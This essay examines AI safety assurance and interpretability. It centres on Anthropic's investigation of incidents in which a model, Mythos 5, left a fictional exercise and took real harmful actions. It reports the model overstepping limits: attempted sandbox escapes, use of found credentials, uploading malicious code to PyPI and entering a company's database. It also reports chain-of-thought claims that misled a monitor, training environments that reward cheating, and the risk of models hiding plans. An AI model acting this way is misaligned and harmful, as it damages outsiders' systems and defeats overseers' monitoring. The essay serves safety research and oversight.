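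Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, and call the returns on a decade of this research "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision, but they barely changed when researchers set some of its layers to random values. A neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla performs one task, and the parts they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

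Chris Potts of Stanford responds to such claims in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* with examples of useful results. In 2013, two researchers used a new way of tracing a network's decisions to find the best ImageNet classifier at the time. The discovery of the attention heads that complete "Aunt" with "Sally" later led to better versions of a rival to the transformer. These examples show that interpretability research has some practical benefit, but most of the improvements were in capability rather than safety.

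Hendrycks and Hiscott's best argument is that a short explanation leaves out odd cases, where risks often arise. This is a serious problem for summaries of behaviour, but less so for explanations of mechanisms. For example, someone who knows how the XOR network f compares its inputs can predict its output even for inputs that aren't bits. But researchers can only partly explain the mechanisms of large models, and partial explanations can miss exceptions too.

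Hendrycks and Hiscott also want researchers to keep looking inside models, but they favour representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing circuits. As evidence, they note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that a model's organisation matters more than any one part. The philosophers Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, also complain that a divide-and-conquer strategy fails to show how a trained system works as a whole. But they conclude that researchers need to do more mechanistic work and coordinate it as life scientists do, because safety depends on understanding how the whole system is organised.

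Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once hoped for this kind of understanding. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead, and that there was no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give robust guarantees. Nanda now sees interpretability as one imperfect layer of protection among several.

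Adding another layer of safety checks helps less if it misses failures for the same reasons as the other layers. If three layers each miss one failure in ten, and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only one failure in a thousand. If all three rely on the same misleading evidence, they might all miss one in ten.

All of these people want to be able to rely on models, but they disagree about how. Before relying on a model where a failure could be catastrophic, anyone would need detectors with known error rates, predictions that hold in untested conditions, explanations of past failures, repairs that last, and a clear statement of where each of these stops being valid. Interpretability has to compete with simpler methods to provide each one.

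### Alarms with known error rates

Imagine a detector that catches 99% of bad cases and raises a false alarm on only 1% of good ones. If one case in 10,000 is bad, a million cases contain 100 bad ones, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are right. In general,

share of alarms that are right = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

where s is the share of bad cases it catches, b is how common bad cases are, and f is the false-alarm rate. When bad cases are rare, the false-alarm rate matters most:

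| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million cases | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

A second detector with the same error rates can also help. If it checks only the cases the first one flagged, about half of the remaining alarms will be right, as long as the two detectors make unrelated mistakes.

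Incidents were far rarer in Anthropic's search than in this example. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious, or one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. Finding all four again doesn't prove that the search misses few incidents, since a method that catches only half of them would still find all four one time in 16. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four.

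When people have to check many flags from automated monitors, they may dismiss some correct ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes monitors that look for flaws in training environments, which are the practice tasks in which models earn rewards. Human reviewers had rejected some correct flags as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer.

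Anthropic also tested whether one of its monitors, which combines a Claude model that reads transcripts with a second filter, would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed Mythos 5's chain of thought and left only the actions and their results. Mythos 5 had kept writing that its environment was simulated, and this had persuaded the monitor too. In another incident, involving an unreleased research model, the monitor would probably have raised no alarm if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. So developers can't rely on always showing the monitor the chain of thought or on always hiding it.

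One reason to use monitors that read activations is that they might still work when the text is misleading. The simplest such monitor is a probe, and more elaborate methods have struggled to beat it. In March 2025, Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. *The Story So Far*, a history of the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that maps of features generally failed to outperform simpler methods at useful tasks such as detecting lies. It adds that a feature apparently for "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no clear connection. The neurons in Shone and Dunlap's November 2026 tests, which were meant to detect harmful text, also have to be measured against simple probes.

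A weakness of probes is that they need labelled examples. Researchers have plenty of harmful messages to train on, but hardly any confirmed cases of a model deceiving its developers on its own initiative. They can train a probe on staged deception, but they don't know its error rate on real deception.

### Predicting what nobody has tested

After the incidents, Anthropic simulated them and ran eight models through each simulation. In one, the model had to retrieve a secret that it couldn't reach by permitted means, and the researchers counted the runs in which it took a severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. In another, the model couldn't complete a coding task without breaching its sandbox, the closed environment it works in, and the researchers counted its attempts to get out.

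| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an escape attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Both tests measure whether a model oversteps limits when given an impossible task, but the rank correlation between the two columns is exactly zero. The true correlation may well be higher, since there are only eight models and the percentages are fairly uncertain. Still, a good result on one test does not guarantee a good result on the other, as Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but did something severely harmful in a third of its runs on the other test.

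The 82% for Mythos 5 is far higher than the rate of real incidents, of which there were four in 481 million transcripts. It is probably too high for ordinary exercises of this kind, since an AI auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. But it suggests that the misbehaviour was rare mainly because the conditions for it were rare. A few dozen tests under the right conditions would have revealed what millions more under the usual conditions might have missed. Choosing the right conditions beforehand would have required a theory of what makes a model overstep.

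One finding from the investigation comes close to such a theory. The researchers replayed Mythos 5's harmful actions after inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped 90% of the time. When one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, it stopped 55% of the time, and the rate fell to 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Without a reminder it never stopped. The other two incidents showed the same pattern. This result, obtained without looking inside the model, lets developers predict that an instruction will lose force as a model keeps working.

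The pattern doesn't show what happens after hundreds of turns, though, and the run by Mythos 5 lasted for 1,881 actions. The unreleased research model raises a similar question. In the incident, it stopped its attack once it had recognised the name of a real company. When the researchers replayed up to ten actions from that point, it stopped in only 5.5% of attempts. If every further stretch of ten actions gave it a new and independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 200 actions about 68% of the time:

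1 − (1 − 0.055)²⁰ ≈ 0.68

But if a model that has decided to continue keeps making the same decision, it could go on indefinitely. Anthropic says it doesn't know which is more likely. Understanding the mechanism could settle this, because the answer depends on whether the model decides afresh each time or carries the decision forward from what it wrote earlier.

### Finding out why it happened

The most serious of the four incidents also shows how much of a failure current methods can explain. Mythos 5 was supposed to attack a fictional company. About 30 actions in, it reached the real internet with credentials it had found during the task. It then tried to get a package containing malicious code onto PyPI, a public website where programmers share Python software. To register an account, it looked for a phone number and for cryptocurrency to pay for one, then found a free email service that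 PyPI accepted. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, probably all of them scanners run by security companies. One leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database.

Throughout, the model described all this as a simulation in its chain of thought. In July, Anthropic therefore reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said.

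Several experiments changed the investigators' minds. They showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and these copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that it was seeing real systems after only 1% of its actions. The investigators also edited the evidence and let the model continue. When they made the signs of a real system clearer just before the model settled on its plan, the share of attempts in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time either way. It always abandoned the original route only when a line stated outright that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of attempts.

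These experiments are good evidence that the stated belief wasn't driving the behaviour. They required no interpretability tools, only the ability to rerun the model from any point with one thing changed. Plane crash investigators can't rerun a flight this way.

The interpretability tools added less. The autoencoders that put activations into words described the environment as real at 44 of the 234 actions where the text called it simulated. Another tool, the template lens, compares an activation with the average activation before a given word. It detected words of doubt, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubts. The autoencoders also described some of the model's later answers as rationalisation, but they may just have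 been describing the text, since the model was writing out an argument for carrying on.

The investigators write that they trust the chain of thought and the model's answers to questions more than the other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This suggests that interpretability tools are still immature, even at Anthropic, which has one of the largest interpretability teams in the world. Relying on the chain of thought is also uncomfortable, because it had just misled the company.

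Nobody found a single root cause in the training. Mild forms of the same biased reasoning appeared in about 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% later, so training had not steadily rewarded it. Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments contributed, because a model that can't solve a task honestly may learn to cheat. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments that reward cheating. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the ordinary models did. The experiment shows that such environments can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that they did so in Mythos 5.

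### Repairs that last

A more specific possible cause was a decision about how to train the model. Anthropic had made two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without a few early training environments that present an impossible task and reward the model only for accepting failure. It left them out of the second version because there was weak evidence that they made models lazy. That version did slightly worse on Anthropic's safety tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

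Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with a wider range of such environments. On a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst, the average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The treatment therefore works at least partly. Anthropic had an early form of it before the incidents but lacked a test sensitive enough to show the benefit.

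In the simulated exercise, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from 82% for Mythos 5 to 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The models were trained separately and differ in many ways, so we can't credit the drop to any one repair. Both newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake. A model that behaves well whenever it thinks a situation is real would be much less worrying than these percentages suggest, but Mythos 5 has mistaken a real environment for a fake one.

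Other repairs are quicker but less reliable. The reminder about scope lost more than half its effect within three turns. While training an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer in its code. The company discarded three days of training to return to a checkpoint from before the habit formed, then changed the environments that had caused it. This repair is thorough, but it works only if developers notice the problem in time and can tell which environments to change.

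Training can also hide a fault without removing it. If developers penalise a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, it may stop writing down plans to misbehave but still misbehave. Anthropic tries to avoid training on the chain of thought for this reason, but in 2026 it discovered that it had accidentally done so in some training runs.

A repair should count as lasting only if the fault stays absent after further training, in situations unlike those used for the repair, and when the model has no reason to suspect a test. Interpretability could help check whether the internal representations behind the fault are gone or merely no longer show in the output, which behavioural tests can't do. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that representation engineering has already made models forget dangerous knowledge and behave more honestly. For the faults behind the 2026 incidents, the only repair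 with published numbers is more and better training.

### Where the assurance ends

The nearest AI equivalent to a bridge's certified load limit is a developer's account of the risks its models pose and of what could make that account wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out such an argument as a chain of claims. These include that models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, and that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", which means that the company would probably know if a model had dangerous aims in most situations. The report also lists ways the argument might fail. Models might be better at hiding things than the company believes, their behaviour might change suddenly with scale, they might recognise tests more often than anyone has noticed, and some faults might appear only in circumstances nobody has found.

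This is more than most products come with, but the claims are graded in words such as "unlikely", and outsiders cannot easily tell what would move a claim from "very unlikely" to "unlikely". According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that nobody noticed for eleven months. An assurance that depends on safeguards is therefore valid only while somebody checks that they are working.

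Outside evaluators are supposed to test such arguments. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their assessment as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal report, so they could check whether the reasoning was coherent but not whether the evidence was sound. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

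In its other reviews from the same year, METR tended to accept the conclusion but dispute the argument for it. For example, an earlier report concluded that the risk from AI that automates research was very low. METR agreed, but its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR gave little weight to a survey of Anthropic's staff because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed.

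METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, mainly questions how sensitive Anthropic's tests were. The model may have recognised some of them as tests, and they had missed some misbehaviour. As of March, METR still agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible, and recommended a deeper investigation. Its doubts are about the tests' error rates, which matter because a clean result is reassuring only if the test would have caught an existing fault.

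METR later got much more access. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared a private version of the August report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This access came with restrictions on what METR could publish. An accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying that it could help other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions, but readers can't check most of the evidence behind them.

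They have to trust METR instead, and not everyone does. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and has ties to Anthropic that would disqualify an accountant from auditing the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Dario Amodei has proposed placing evaluators such as METR inside AI companies, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators embed in banks. But those supervisors answer to a government, whereas Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR also lacks the power of a drug regulator, which can keep a medicine off the market, while Anthropic could have vetoed the October review.
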